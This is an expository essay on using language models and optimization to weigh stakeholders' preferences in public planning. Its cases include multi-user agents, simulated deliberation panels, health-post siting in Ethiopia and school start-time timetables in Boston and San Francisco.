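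The wording of the question also matters. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had models play one of four pirates dividing a treasure and compared their answers with those of 150 people given the same cases. The models agreed with their human counterparts 55 to 67 percent of the time and were generally stricter about what counts as fair. Han and colleagues also read the reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, with everyone's share visible, these models checked whether it was worth at least a quarter of the total or whether another pirate's looked better. When asked whether to swap, they reasoned about their own gain. An official who rewrites a form could therefore unintentionally change the standard of fairness a model applies.

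### What an agency leaves open

Suppose a housing office asks a language model, without specifying an aggregation rule, to settle conflicts between tenants over the use of a shared building. The result depends partly on which model the office has bought. In Du's film cases, when the model was left to choose the rule, replacing Qwen with Claude would have changed the recommendation in at least 45 percent of conflicts. A routine change of supplier could likewise change the tenants' outcomes without any official deciding to change the policy. Some tenants would also get a different answer if a clerk ran the request again.

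This is a problem for accountability. A tribunal could ask the office why one tenant's strong preference outweighed another's moderate objection, but the office would have no adopted rule to check the decision against. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that aggregation rules express different moral priorities, so in high-stakes settings good predictive performance is not enough to justify the choice of rule, which may need participatory or institutional justification.

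The obvious remedy is for the office to adopt a rule and name it in the prompt. Du's 1,500 correct answers suggest that this works for small tables of numbers, but it is less certain that models will apply stated weights correctly. Yamin and colleagues gave the models explicit penalties for missed illnesses and false alarms. The models' decisions usually shifted in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5's decisions shifted in the wrong direction in 12.5 percent of settings with high reasoning effort and 25 percent with minimal effort. Once the ratings are numbers, ordinary code can add them up or find the minimum, so the office doesn't need a language model for that step.

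Du's audit can't show how often any of this would happen in a public office. It covers two users, five options and one exchange, with no public decision at stake. Du selected the conflict cases because the rules disagreed, so they don't show how common such disagreement is. The people in the film data rated films individually and never had to choose one together. The users also gave numbers, so the audit skipped the translation step that caused so much trouble in the maternal health simulations.

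The audit also assumes that a 4 from one person means the same as a 4 from another. If User 2 in the example is a generous rater and the office halves that user's ratings, C's sum falls to 5.5 and D's to 6, so D wins under both rules.

### When some users outrank others

Workplace systems often rank their users, which avoids the question of fairness. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models that each served several people at once. They describe the general task as maximizing a weighted sum of the users' satisfaction, with weights set by someone outside the model. In their test of conflicting instructions, a higher-ranking person's instruction overrides a lower-ranking person's, so there is a correct answer.

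GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored 96.9 out of 100 at selecting which instructions to follow. Carrying them out was harder when users disagreed, so even a clear rule doesn't guarantee that every user gets what it entitles them to. Accuracy fell from 94.2 percent with compatible requests to 86.8 percent with conflicting ones for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 94.2 to 91.2 percent for the open-weight model GLM-5.3.

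*Harness-MU* (2026) proposes a design that writes such a rule down, so an auditor can read it. The rule weights each user's satisfaction by that user's level of authority and treats the core goals of the highest-ranking users as fixed. For a public service, somebody would still have to decide what level of authority a resident has compared with a clerk or a department head. Yang and colleagues warn against using seniority to decide this. They argue that authority should come from an explicit policy open to audit, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

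### Simulated panels and plain averages

An agency could give several copies of a language model the roles of different stakeholders and let them discuss the weights, instead of collecting preferences from people. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) compared such discussions with simple averaging for an outpatient clinic. Three agents represented patient intake, the medical provider and the scheduler. Each rated, from 1 to 9, the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime.

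At first, each agent gave its own role's concern clearly more weight than the other two agents did. This held in all 12 comparisons, which covered three agents in four clinic situations. The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds.

| Method | Role difference remains | Unclear | Role difference reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents exchange ratings | 3 | 3 | 6 |
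| Agents exchange ratings and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Ratings move towards the average | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging brings the ratings closer together without changing their order, so some differences remain by construction. That result doesn't show whether the original ratings were right. The discussions are more informative. The agents cited one another's arguments in about 96 percent of valid turns in the last two rounds, so the transcripts look like real debate, yet the provider's agent could end up giving overtime less weight than the others did.

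The weights affect both waiting time and overtime in the schedule. In a clinic session with seven patients, one set produced 23 minutes of total waiting and 16 minutes of overtime, while another produced 50 minutes of waiting and 6 minutes of overtime.

Asking the agents to choose between two options did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, on emergency departments, a 9-billion-parameter model picked whichever option came first in 85 to 90 percent of comparisons, and a 27-billion-parameter model did so in 69 to 82 percent. Boresta and colleagues tested only small models from the Qwen3.5 family, so larger models may do better. They also had no human ratings for comparison.

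Averaging people's weights is easier to inspect, but it is also an aggregation rule. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) shows that if each person's score for a plan is a weighted sum of its outcomes, scoring the plan with everyone's average weights gives the same result as averaging everyone's scores. Averaging weights is therefore the utilitarian rule, and it requires the weights to be on a common scale.

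Averaging can also make participation pointless. In *AGORA*, Cho and Wu (2026) simulated public meetings about bus networks with eight different audiences, such as wealthy older residents or people who depend on buses. A program without a language model averaged each audience's preferences and picked the best plan from a fixed list. It picked the same plan for all eight. The preferences differed between audiences, but not by enough to change the plan, as with a weight below 1.5 in the snowplough example.

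When language-model agents discussed and revised the plan, the results varied between audiences, but not by a statistically significant amount. The discussion had a much larger effect. On the smaller network, it cut operating costs by more than half. It also reduced the share of trips without a transfer from 99 percent to between 77 and 80 percent, whichever audience attended.

Simulated discussion might still be useful if it predicted what real people would decide. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this against a 2017 South Korean panel on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, they created 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents. Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming construction rose from 57.0 percent at the start to 59.2 percent at the end. The simulated debates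 ended with a majority against resuming for all six models.

Every model gave the panel's actual recommendation when asked directly, so lack of knowledge does not explain the error. The exchange between agents also had little effect. When each agent saw only its own earlier statements, final support differed from the debate result by at most 9 percentage points.

*Preserving Disagreement* (2026) describes a related failure, in which agents with minority views give them up when the majority's arguments sound more compelling. Using a different language model for each viewpoint reduced this false consensus, but it does not make the agents representative of anyone. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to find arguments for people to consider, but they had no data to test this.

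## Health posts in Ethiopia: limiting how far written advice can move a plan

Ethiopia's Ministry of Health is upgrading some rural health posts to also handle childbirth, postnatal care and chronic disease. According to *Optimizing Health Coverage in Ethiopia* (Choo, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025), the ministry's roadmap calls for more than 2,000 of these comprehensive posts, at $300,000 to $400,000 each before staff and equipment. The total would be at least $600 million. By their count, 260 posts were open and 183 were under construction. Each year's budget covers only a fraction of the remaining posts, so the ministry has to decide which places get one next.

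Software can work out which sites would bring the most people within walking distance of care. Experts know things the data leave out, such as which terrain is hard to cross, and usually share this knowledge in words. In *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026) write that expert judgement and negotiation still dominate the final choices. With the Ethiopian Public Health Institute and the ministry, they designed LEG (Large language model and Extended Greedy), a system that lets written advice change a computed plan up to a limit.

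The Decision-Language Model and the Social Choice Language Model have no such limit. In both, the language model writes the whole reward function, so a request can displace the original goal. LEG's feedback loop comes from VORTEX, which keeps the original goal and adds to it.

### A bonus on top of the original goal

*VORTEX*, by Guojun Xiong and Milind Tambe, keeps the existing reward function and adds a bonus to it. In their simulation of maternal health calls, the original reward is 0.8 for an engaged mother and 0.2 for one who is not engaged. When a user asks to favour older mothers, the language model writes a small bonus or penalty for each age, income and education level. These adjustments count only if the mother gets a call. The solver then plans the calls using the combined reward. The program compares the original reward and the older mothers' share of calls with those from the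 previous round, and adds written feedback based on the comparison to the next prompt.

As Xiong and Tambe say, people can steer the system this way without specifying a trade-off weight, but the size of the bonus acts as one. The proof that the loop ends on the Pareto frontier assumes that the language model's reading of the request corresponds to "some implicit scalarization weight λ". As λ goes from 0 to 1, the weight shifts from the preference to the original goal. Different values can lead to different points on the frontier, and the proof doesn't determine which value the user gets.

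In practice, the instructions around the user's request do much to limit how far written advice can move a plan. The published prompt, rather than the user, sets a target of 50 percent of calls for the favoured group and suggests bonuses between −0.02 and +0.02.

If the planner looks only one week ahead, whoever wrote the prompt had already decided, by suggesting this range, that a bonus for age alone would not put an older mother ahead of a younger one who is otherwise the same. Engagement is worth 0.6 (0.8 minus 0.2), so a bonus gap of 0.03 between older and younger mothers offsets a 5-point difference in how much a call raises their chance of listening. In the simulation, a call always raises the younger mother's chance by 10 points more, so putting the older mother first would take a gap of more than 0.06, and the range allows at most 0.04.

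In a published log, the loop responds to a request to favour older mothers. The language model gave them a bonus of 0.02 and younger mothers a penalty of 0.01. The older mothers' share of calls rose from 47.6 to 53.3 percent, and the original reward fell by about 0.7 percent. The feedback noted that the plan had met the 50 percent target but still recommended a larger bonus to reach it. In the next round the language model kept the bonus at 0.02, the top of the suggested range. The convergence proof requires feedback that points in roughly the right direction on average, but here it pointed the wrong way.

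Requests to "slightly prefer" a group could also have large effects. In the main experiment, favouring mothers with low incomes raised their share of calls from 22 to 75 percent, although they made up half the population. A user who thinks this is too much can give more feedback and run the system again. Xiong and Tambe show two runs that started from the same point and settled on different balances. A user who keeps rerunning the system until the plan looks right is choosing a weight without seeing it. An auditor could find the bonuses in the log, but would need a calculation like the one above to see what was given up for them.

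A large enough bonus would outweigh the original reward even if the formula keeps it, so LEG sets an explicit floor.

### From advice sentences to building sites

LEG's objective function is the number of people who can walk to a suitable health facility within two hours. It divides the map into squares of one kilometre by one kilometre, each with a projected population for 2026. The system then works as follows:

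1. A greedy algorithm places the posts one at a time, always in the square that adds the most newly covered people. This gives a first plan and a number of posts for each district.
2. A language model reads the advice sentences along with each district's population, existing coverage and number of posts. It then moves one or two posts between districts.
3. A "guided greedy" algorithm chooses the exact squares. It follows the new district numbers unless they fail a coverage test.
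4. The program calculates how coverage and the district numbers have changed. The language model writes feedback on how to fit the advice better, and the feedback goes into the next prompt.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds. Unlike VORTEX, LEG doesn't use the language model to produce a reward function. Trabelsi and colleagues see turning every piece of advice into a formula as a practical bottleneck.

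Two settings between 0 and 1 control the coverage test. The first, α, is the share of posts that must pass it. The second, β, sets the threshold for passing. An advised site passes if it adds at least β times as many people to coverage as the best site anywhere. If it fails, the best site gets the post.

In Trabelsi and colleagues' small example, there are two districts, and the language model has assigned all three posts to district 1. With α at 0.25 and β at 0.5, only the first post has to pass the test. The numbers are counts of the people each site would add.

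| Post | Best site anywhere | Best site in district 1 | Site chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4 | 10, in district 2 |
| Second | 8 | 4 | 4, in district 1 |
| Third | 8 | 3 | 3, in district 1 |

The advised site for the first post fails because 4 is less than half of 10, so district 2 gets a post the language model did not assign it. After that, the algorithm follows the district numbers. The three posts cover 17 people, while the plain greedy algorithm would have covered 18 with its first two posts.

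### What the coverage guarantee promises

Trabelsi and colleagues prove that the final plan covers at least 1 − e^(−αβ) times as many people as the best possible plan. They extend the proof to budgets that arrive year by year, with earlier posts staying in place.

This example sets β to 1 and the budget to 20 posts. Adding all 20 posts of the best plan to an unfinished plan would close the gap in coverage between them. Having other posts nearby never increases the number of people a post adds, so at least one of those 20 would close at least a twentieth of the gap by itself. The greedy choice does at least as well, leaving at most 95 percent of the gap. With α at 0.25, five posts must meet this standard, so at most 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, of the gap remains after them. The plan therefore reaches at least 23 percent of the best possible coverage. For larger budgets, this minimum falls towards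 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22 percent.

| α, with β = 1 | Posts placed for coverage alone, out of 20 | Guaranteed share of the best possible coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 39% |
| 1 | 20 | 63% |

The guaranteed minimum is only 63 percent even when advice has no influence, because an early greedy choice can limit what later ones can achieve. These are worst cases, and a real plan may do far better.

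With β at 1, the program uses a shortcut in which it places the α share of posts first, then tells the language model not to give any district fewer posts than it received in that step. The language model's answers sometimes broke these minimums, more often when the minimums were high, so the program retries. The guarantee therefore depends on ordinary code that checks the language model's answer.

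A ministry could set a simpler and stronger floor. The program already has the first greedy plan, so it could reject any later plan that covers fewer than 90 percent as many people as that one. Since the greedy plan reaches at least 63 percent of the optimum, the final plan would reach at least 57 percent. Advice could still move any post as long as total coverage stayed above the floor, and officials would find "at least 90 percent of the people" easier to debate than a value of α.

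### Who wrote the advice

Trabelsi and colleagues tested LEG on data from the Afar, Somali and Benishangul Gumuz regions. They mainly compared two kinds of feedback. In one version, the language model wrote a reflection on the last plan, and in the other it received the changes as numbers with general instructions. Written reflections led to higher advice scores in all three regions, with the largest difference in Benishangul Gumuz. Plans from the version with numbers covered slightly more people.

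Both versions met the coverage guarantee, but this comparison used α = 0, where the guarantee is zero and even a plan with no posts would meet it. The guided greedy algorithm still picked the best squares within each district, which limits how much bad advice can reduce coverage.

A second experiment varied α with β fixed at 1. Higher values of α generally increased coverage and lowered the advice score, as intended. In Afar, raising α from 0 to 0.25 had little effect on coverage, so a formal guarantee may make little difference to the actual plan.

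Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, not Ethiopian experts, wrote the advice in these experiments. It wrote 20 sentences, five in the role of each of four experts, and was prompted to include contradictions between them. The same model then wrote the function that scored how well a plan followed the advice. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, proposed the district numbers.

The results therefore show that one Gemini model can move a plan towards advice written by a second, as measured by a function that the second also wrote. Ethiopian experts might not agree that the plan followed their own advice. As with the Social Choice Language Model, the score would not reveal if both models misread a phrase in the same way. Testing alignment with stakeholders would require real experts to write the advice and judge the plans, preferably without knowing which method produced each one.

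The scoring function also depends only on the number of posts in each district. An expert might warn that a river cuts off one village in the rainy season, but moving the post to the other bank would not change the score.

The published example of feedback contains another translation problem. The language model described an increase from 12 to 14 districts with posts as "better coverage". In the objective function, coverage means the number of people within two hours' walk of a post, which can fall even when more districts have one.

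The feedback prompt handles contradictions between sentences by requesting a plan with a higher "sum of contributions" across them, which is the utilitarian rule. Each sentence therefore counts as a voter, as each clause does in the Social Choice Language Model. The four invented experts had equal votes only because each had five sentences.

Choo and colleagues used real expert choices, though not written advice. Their algorithm kept some of the sites where regional planners had already built comprehensive posts and chose the rest greedily. The plain greedy plan covered more people than the planners' sites in every district studied, but in 25 districts the combined plan covered more than either. Expert choices can therefore improve a greedy plan even when coverage is the only measure. The comparison can't show whether the planners had good reasons for choosing sites that covered fewer people.

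### Choosing the limit

Trabelsi and colleagues intend Ethiopian stakeholders to set α and β, and they expect regions to choose different values, but they don't specify who in each region would choose. Advisers have a stake in the choice because the settings determine how much influence they have over where everyone else gets care. A regional council or the ministry could set the values before anyone submits advice and publish them. Otherwise an official could try several values and keep the ones that produce a favoured site.

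Two settings with the same guarantee can also distribute influence differently. Setting α to 0.5 and β to 1 guarantees 39 percent, and so does setting α to 1 and β to 0.5. In the first case, coverage alone decides half the posts and advice can decide the districts for the other half. In the second, advice can affect every post, but only if the advised site adds at least half as many people as the best one. An adviser from a thinly populated district would probably prefer the first, because sites there might never add enough people to qualify under the second.

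A floor on total coverage gives limited protection to people who wrote no advice. Suppose the best plan would cover 100,000 people, 60,000 in districts with advisers and 40,000 in districts without. A plan that covers only the 60,000 would satisfy a 39 percent floor. The posts placed for coverage alone might go to the districts without advisers, but only if enough people live close together there. A remote district with few people and no adviser could get no posts, whether placed for coverage or on advice.

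Raising α can also block advice that would help such a district. Trabelsi and colleagues defend some loss of coverage on the grounds that experts may want to put districts with poor health first, even if fewer people benefit.

Choo and colleagues' own planning tool, the Health Access Resource Planner (HARP), protects districts more directly. It gives each district a target share of the new posts, based for example on how many women give birth at home without assistance. Each year it makes the largest shortfall from any district's target as small as the budget allows. When Choo and colleagues planned for coverage alone, at least one district always got none of its target share. Adding the targets reduced coverage somewhat, though the relative loss shrank as budgets grew. A district can benefit from a target without anyone writing on its behalf, although someone still has to choose the health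 indicator behind the target.

### Use in planning

There is no public record of the ministry choosing a site with LEG or HARP. Ministry officials are among HARP's co-authors, but the team describes its results as a proof of concept, not official policy recommendations. Trabelsi and colleagues likewise say their findings do not represent official positions. Early siting decisions used AccessMod, a World Health Organization tool that estimates travel times to care.

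Getting this kind of planning adopted is a problem beyond Ethiopia. *Optimization-based strategic planning for geographical healthcare accessibility in developing countries* (2026), a review of two decades of work, recommends combining optimization with problem structuring methods, in which participants work out together what the problem is before anyone builds the model. In Ethiopia, participants might have questioned whether walking time is the right measure of access.

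*Implementation of the Health Extension Program Optimization Roadmap* draws on interviews and group discussions with 40 people in Shashemene, a district in the Oromia region. It reports that three comprehensive posts were operating there in May and June 2025, but that supply shortages and staff grievances made their services inconsistent. LEG's objective function would count everyone within two hours' walk of those posts as covered, whether or not the posts had medicine. Changing α would not correct this, and an adviser who pointed out the problem could at most get posts moved to another district.

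## School start times in Boston and San Francisco

The plans from the steering systems for India and Ethiopia have not yet been presented to the people they would affect. Boston's public school district presented a timetable computed by researchers to those it would affect in December 2017, and shelved it two weeks after a unanimous vote in its favour. Officials and researchers had turned people's views into goals and weights by hand, without a language model. San Francisco later let officials explore the options in a spreadsheet, and researchers have since tested a chatbot as a replacement.

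### What went into Boston's formula

A bus can serve several schools in one morning if the schools start at different times. In 1990 Boston put its schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and planned to rotate the groups every five years, but never did. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, report that by 2017 about 74 percent of high school students started before 8:00, although research links early starts to poor sleep and health in teenagers. Economically disadvantaged high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30. Elementary schools started later in wealthier neighbourhoods. Transport took more than a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget.

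The three researchers, then at MIT, began with the bus routes. Their plan needed 530 buses, down from 650 under the old one, and the district took 50 off the road in the first year, saving about $5 million. Changing the start times as well could cut the number needed to 450.

Their program assigns a penalty to each possible start time at each school. A high school start time before 8:00, for example, might get a penalty of 1 per student. Some penalties depend on the start times of two schools, because a bus can go from one to the other only if it has enough time in between. The program looks for the timetable with the lowest weighted total penalty.

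The same method can handle equity between groups of schools. Suppose each group has one school, and a timetable scores *a* for one school and *b* for the other, with higher scores being worse. The program can penalize the squared gap, (*a* − *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab*. The first two terms each depend on one school and the last depends on the pair, so all three fit the formula. The penalty is 0 if both scores are 5, but 4 if they are 1 and 3. Optimizing for equity alone would select the first timetable, even though the second is better for both schools. In the full formula, the district sets the weight given to equity.

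### From a survey to weights

The district first tried to measure what people wanted by asking parents and staff to rate start times from 7:00 to 9:30, at 15-minute intervals, on a scale of 1 to 7. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the School Committee, reports that 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff members answered.

Bertsimas and colleagues then rescaled the grades so that each person's favourite time scored 1 and least favourite 0. They did this to stop generous and harsh graders from distorting the average, but it also removes information about how much people care. In this invented example, parent B likes every time and grades none below 6.

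| | 7:30 | 8:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent A's grades | 1 | 7 |
| Parent B's grades | 7 | 6 |
| Sum of grades | 8 | 13 |
| Parent A, rescaled | 0 | 1 |
| Parent B, rescaled | 1 | 0 |
| Sum after rescaling | 1 | 1 |

8:00 wins easily on the original grades, but the two times tie after rescaling. Rescaling gives both parents' opinions equal weight, even though parent A may be unable to get a child to school by 7:30 and parent B may barely notice the difference.

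The district decided to count parents' preferences twice as much as those of staff. Because some schools had few responses, the researchers added three imaginary parents, each with the average preferences of all surveyed parents, to every school. At a school with only three real parent responses, the imaginary parents would supply half of the parents' score. Response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged students, so this correction probably diluted the views of those schools' parents the most.

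The district eventually dropped the preference score as a goal. Its presentation shows that among 76 parents at one large elementary school, every start time had at least one who liked it and one who disliked it. That is a weak reason to set preferences aside, because 76 people rarely agree on anything, and times between 8:00 and 8:30 were clearly the most popular across the district. Cost was a better reason, since Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that each additional point of community satisfaction could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars.

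Officials turned to broader values, which they had gathered at meetings and through the survey. Four goals came out of this:

- As many high school students as possible should start after 8:00.
- As few elementary students as possible should finish after 4:00.
- Schools with many special education students should get priority.
- Savings on buses should go to classrooms.

The district wanted to achieve all four goals equitably. People had also asked for more care before and after school, but that request did not become a goal. An elementary school that starts much earlier also finishes earlier, while many parents are still at work. The list also left out keeping each school close to its existing start time. The program could have penalized large changes, and Bertsimas and colleagues list this among the options they explored with the district.

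The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district chose one of the resulting scenarios. The survey did not produce the weights. A 22-member working group advised on the changes. The presentation describes two members as parents and three as high school students, while most of the others worked in schools or in school and city administration. About 300 community members attended 17 events. The presentation's total of about 20,000 people "engaged" seems to include more than 10,000 website views.

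### The protest and the withdrawal

In December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a policy that all future timetables should optimize the new criteria. The proposed times did extremely well on those criteria. They would cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74 to 6 percent, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 percent. The district could also put up to $18 million into classrooms.

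The plan would also have changed the start times of 85 percent of schools, with a median change of one hour. Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times* reported that 17 schools, mostly for younger children, would start at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later. A petition posted on a Thursday night had more than 4,500 signatures by Sunday morning. Many of the angry parents supported later starts for high schools but did not see why their own school's start time had to change so much. One parent, whose school teaches children with and without disabilities together, questioned "the human aspect of the algorithm" and wondered whether anyone had considered leaving that school out.

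City councillors and community groups complained too. Two weeks after the vote, the district announced it was shelving the plan, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Arthur Delarue now teaches. Bertsimas and colleagues describe the decision as a delay to allow more time to adjust the weights and constraints, but the new times never took effect. The researchers kept working on the bus routes.

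According to one reading of these events, privileged parents blocked a fairer plan. Its withdrawal left in place the old timetable, which was worse for disadvantaged teenagers. Late-starting elementary schools, the only ones that could move two hours earlier, were more common in wealthier neighbourhoods, so those neighbourhoods may well have had more than their share of the 17 schools. Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that an algorithm lets leaders decide by a standard the community has agreed on instead of the "political whims of special interest groups".

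But a neighbourhood's income is an unreliable guide to who attends its schools, because Boston lets families choose from a wide area. The petition's total does not show how rich or poor the signers were, and the survey did not establish whether richer and poorer families want different times for their younger children. A poor parent with a fixed shift could have as much reason to object to a two-hour change as a wealthy parent. A claim of capture needs a benchmark, and the criteria that an official body had just adopted provide one, because the withdrawal departed from them. There is still no evidence about who made the district change its mind.

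The other reading is that the district shut families out of a choice that was theirs. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, write that the Boston attempt failed because stakeholders felt excluded. Sébastien Martin had worked on the Boston plan, so he is partly judging his own project. Thousands of people had taken part, but mostly by grading start times that then dropped out of the formula or by discussing general goals. Someone can agree with all four goals without knowing that they would move a particular elementary school from 9:30 to 7:30.

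This second reading is weakest in its use of the word "theirs". Families at each school cannot just choose their own time, because moving one school changes which buses are free for others. Giving every school a veto would have kept a timetable that suited many disadvantaged teenagers badly. Dimitris Bertsimas told K-12 Dive that it is hard to see the big picture "when your kids are affected negatively".

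The published record supports the complaint about exclusion better than the complaint about privilege. People objected most to how much start times would change, but the main goals did not include this, so people could not give it a weight. Including it would have meant smaller gains for teenagers or more buses, but the committee could have seen that trade-off before it voted.

### A spreadsheet for San Francisco

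In December 2020, the San Francisco Unified School District asked Delarue for help. A state law would soon require high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 a.m. and middle schools no earlier than 8:00 a.m. The district had 133 schools and more than 50,000 students. Before the pandemic, its schools had used as many as 18 different start times.

Delarue, Zhen Lian and Martin aimed for good enough schedules rather than the best one. A simpler estimate of bus costs let them compute a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. They generated a few thousand reasonable schedules and put them into a Google spreadsheet, where users could tick boxes for the conditions they cared about and see the best remaining options. If a condition raised bus costs too much, users could untick it and try another. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start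 Times* (2025) adds that users could see how each choice affected community preferences and existing routines.

It is less clear who those users were. Drossman and colleagues later wrote that principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators explored the options. But the abstract of the study itself, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* by Delarue, Lian and Martin, mentions only policymakers, and INFORMS refers to district leaders. The tools helped officials understand what was possible, but parents may have had much less direct control than Drossman and colleagues suggest.

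By April 2021 the San Francisco district had chosen three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. It announced the new schedules in May (SFUSD, 2021), and they took effect when classrooms fully reopened in August. The schedules save nearly $5.5 million a year on buses, and many neighbouring elementary schools now end the day at the same time, which helps with teacher training. According to Delarue and colleagues, San Francisco was the first American district to implement a change of start times based on optimization.

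San Francisco and Boston differed in more than their tools. San Francisco had a legal deadline, and its students were learning at home, so the new times took effect when they returned to school, which would have disrupted routines anyway. Boston had no such law and asked families to give up times they were using. The two cases therefore can't show how much of San Francisco's success came from the spreadsheet.

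The San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) surveyed elementary families and staff in spring 2022. It had already decided to keep nearly all start times for the following school year (SFUSD, 2022), so the answers could influence only later decisions. Delarue and colleagues describe a survey of about 27,000 parents and staff, and INFORMS reports that a majority approved of the changes.

*Surprise?* (Patel 2023), a student poster from Georgia Tech, analyses 6,304 responses. The larger figure may count the people invited, which would make the response rate about 23 percent. Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly above neutral. It was 3.41 among Asian families, 3.24 among white families and 2.98 among African American families. Adjusting for the district's make-up changed the overall average by at most 0.04, but such adjustments cannot correct for differences between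 respondents and non-respondents in the same group.

Getting a preferred time mattered much more. Parents who got their first choice averaged 4.09, those who got their second 2.73, and those who got their third 1.84. If these three groups include everyone counted in the overall average, between 39 and 63 percent of respondents got their first choice. Many families still got a time they did not want, even though officials could explore thousands of schedules.

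### A chatbot in place of the spreadsheet

Users of the San Francisco spreadsheet had to know which box to tick. Drossman and colleagues tested whether users could instead describe their concerns to a chatbot that changes the formula, runs the solver and reports the new schedule.

The reduced problem covers 10 San Francisco schools with 5,857 bus-riding students and the same three start times, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible schedules. The formula has two general goals: to keep down the largest number of students starting at the same time, which stands in for bus costs, and to keep down the average change from current start times, which was missing from Boston's list of goals.

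A language model also played the people in these conversations, in roles such as parent, principal or transport coordinator. Drossman and colleagues wrote 109 sets of preferences and gave each set to four different simulated speakers, two vague and two precise. Each of the 436 speakers talked to eight versions of the chatbot, for a total of 3,488 conversations.

In a published example, a parent at Ortega, a pre-kindergarten, asks for an earlier start. The instructions give this parent 0.252 points if Ortega starts at 7:50 and 0.126 if it starts at 8:40. The parent also gets 0.416 points if the average change is no more than 11.5 minutes, and 0.332 if the peak stays below 2,500 students. The table shows the parent's score for the main schedules in the conversation.

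| Schedule | Ortega starts | Average change | Peak | Parent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial proposal | 9:30 | 8.5 minutes | 2,565 | 0.416 |
| Earliest start | 7:50 | 19.5 minutes | 2,453 | 0.584 |
| Middle start | 8:40 | 11.5 minutes | 2,565 | 0.542 |
| Final schedule | 9:30 | 11.5 minutes | 2,453 | 0.748 |

The final schedule is the best one for this parent, even though Ortega starts at the latest time. A program that only carried out the opening request would have stopped at 7:50. Drossman and colleagues see this as a strength of conversation, because people often discover what they care about only when they see a proposal.

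In the simulation this is easy to check because the researchers wrote the parent's preferences in advance. With a real parent, the transcript could look the same whether the parent had learned something or had just grown tired of hearing that an earlier start was impossible. To tell the difference, a district would need to ask the parent again later, away from the chatbot.

The chatbot in the main test could change the formula only with four fixed tools: fixing or forbidding a school's start time, changing a goal's weight, capping a goal, or removing a constraint. With this design, conversations reached the speaker's best schedule 65.1 percent of the time. A single request and reply did so 16.7 percent of the time, or 26.3 percent when the speaker was told to share everything at once.

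Part of this large difference comes from the set-up. A conversation lasted 6.5 turns on average and counted as a success if any schedule in it was the best one, while a single exchange usually had one chance. The speakers could also use a tool that calculated whether a schedule was the best possible for them. Real parents have no such tool, so they might stop too early or keep searching for a better schedule that doesn't exist.

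Other versions of the chatbot wrote their own code, with worse results. In one conversation, the principal of Everett Middle School wanted a later start, and the chatbot offered to see what would happen if some schools had no start time. The principal agreed, and the chatbot changed the formula so that McCoppin, a pre-kindergarten with 225 bus riders, no longer needed a start time. The principal had unknowingly approved a change that could leave another school out of the timetable. This mistake is impossible with the four tools, because none of them can remove the rule that every school gets one start time.

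### Vague and precise speakers

Vague speakers were told to avoid numbers and firm demands, and to say things like "mornings are hard for families". Precise speakers gave targets, such as keeping the peak below 2,100 students. Each set of preferences appeared in both styles, so the comparison isolates the effect of wording. The table shows how often the chatbot with fixed tools found the speaker's best schedule.

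| | Vague | Precise | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exchange | 15.6% | 17.9% | 2.3 |
| Single exchange, speaker shares everything | 19.3% | 33.5% | 14.2 |
| Conversation | 56.9% | 73.4% | 16.5 |
| Conversation, yes-or-no feedback | 44.0% | 70.6% | 26.6 |
| Conversation, detailed feedback | 69.7% | 76.1% | 6.4 |

Drossman and colleagues stress that the gap between the styles is small compared with the benefit of having a conversation at all. Vague speakers in a conversation did far better than precise speakers in a single exchange. But conversation helped precise speakers more, so the gap in success rates grew from 2.3 to 16.5 percentage points. Average scores were closer, at 0.91 for vague speakers and 0.95 for precise ones, where 1 is the best achievable. Vague speakers usually got a decent schedule but were more likely to miss their best one.

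The last two rows divide the conversations by how much the speakers knew about their own reaction to a schedule. With yes-or-no feedback, a speaker learned only whether the schedule was the best possible. With detailed feedback, the speaker also learned which wishes it had met and which limit it had missed. Detailed feedback raised the vague speakers' success rate by almost 26 points and the precise speakers' by less than 6. Vague speakers with yes-or-no feedback did worst, even though they had the longest conversations, averaging 8.5 turns against 6.1 for precise speakers.

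This suggests that a district could remedy the problem without requiring anyone to use technical language, by showing every user how a proposal affects each concern they have raised. It could show, for instance, that a child's start time has improved but more schools would have to change. But the detailed feedback in the experiment came from preferences the researchers already knew, so a real system would first have to find out what users' concerns are.

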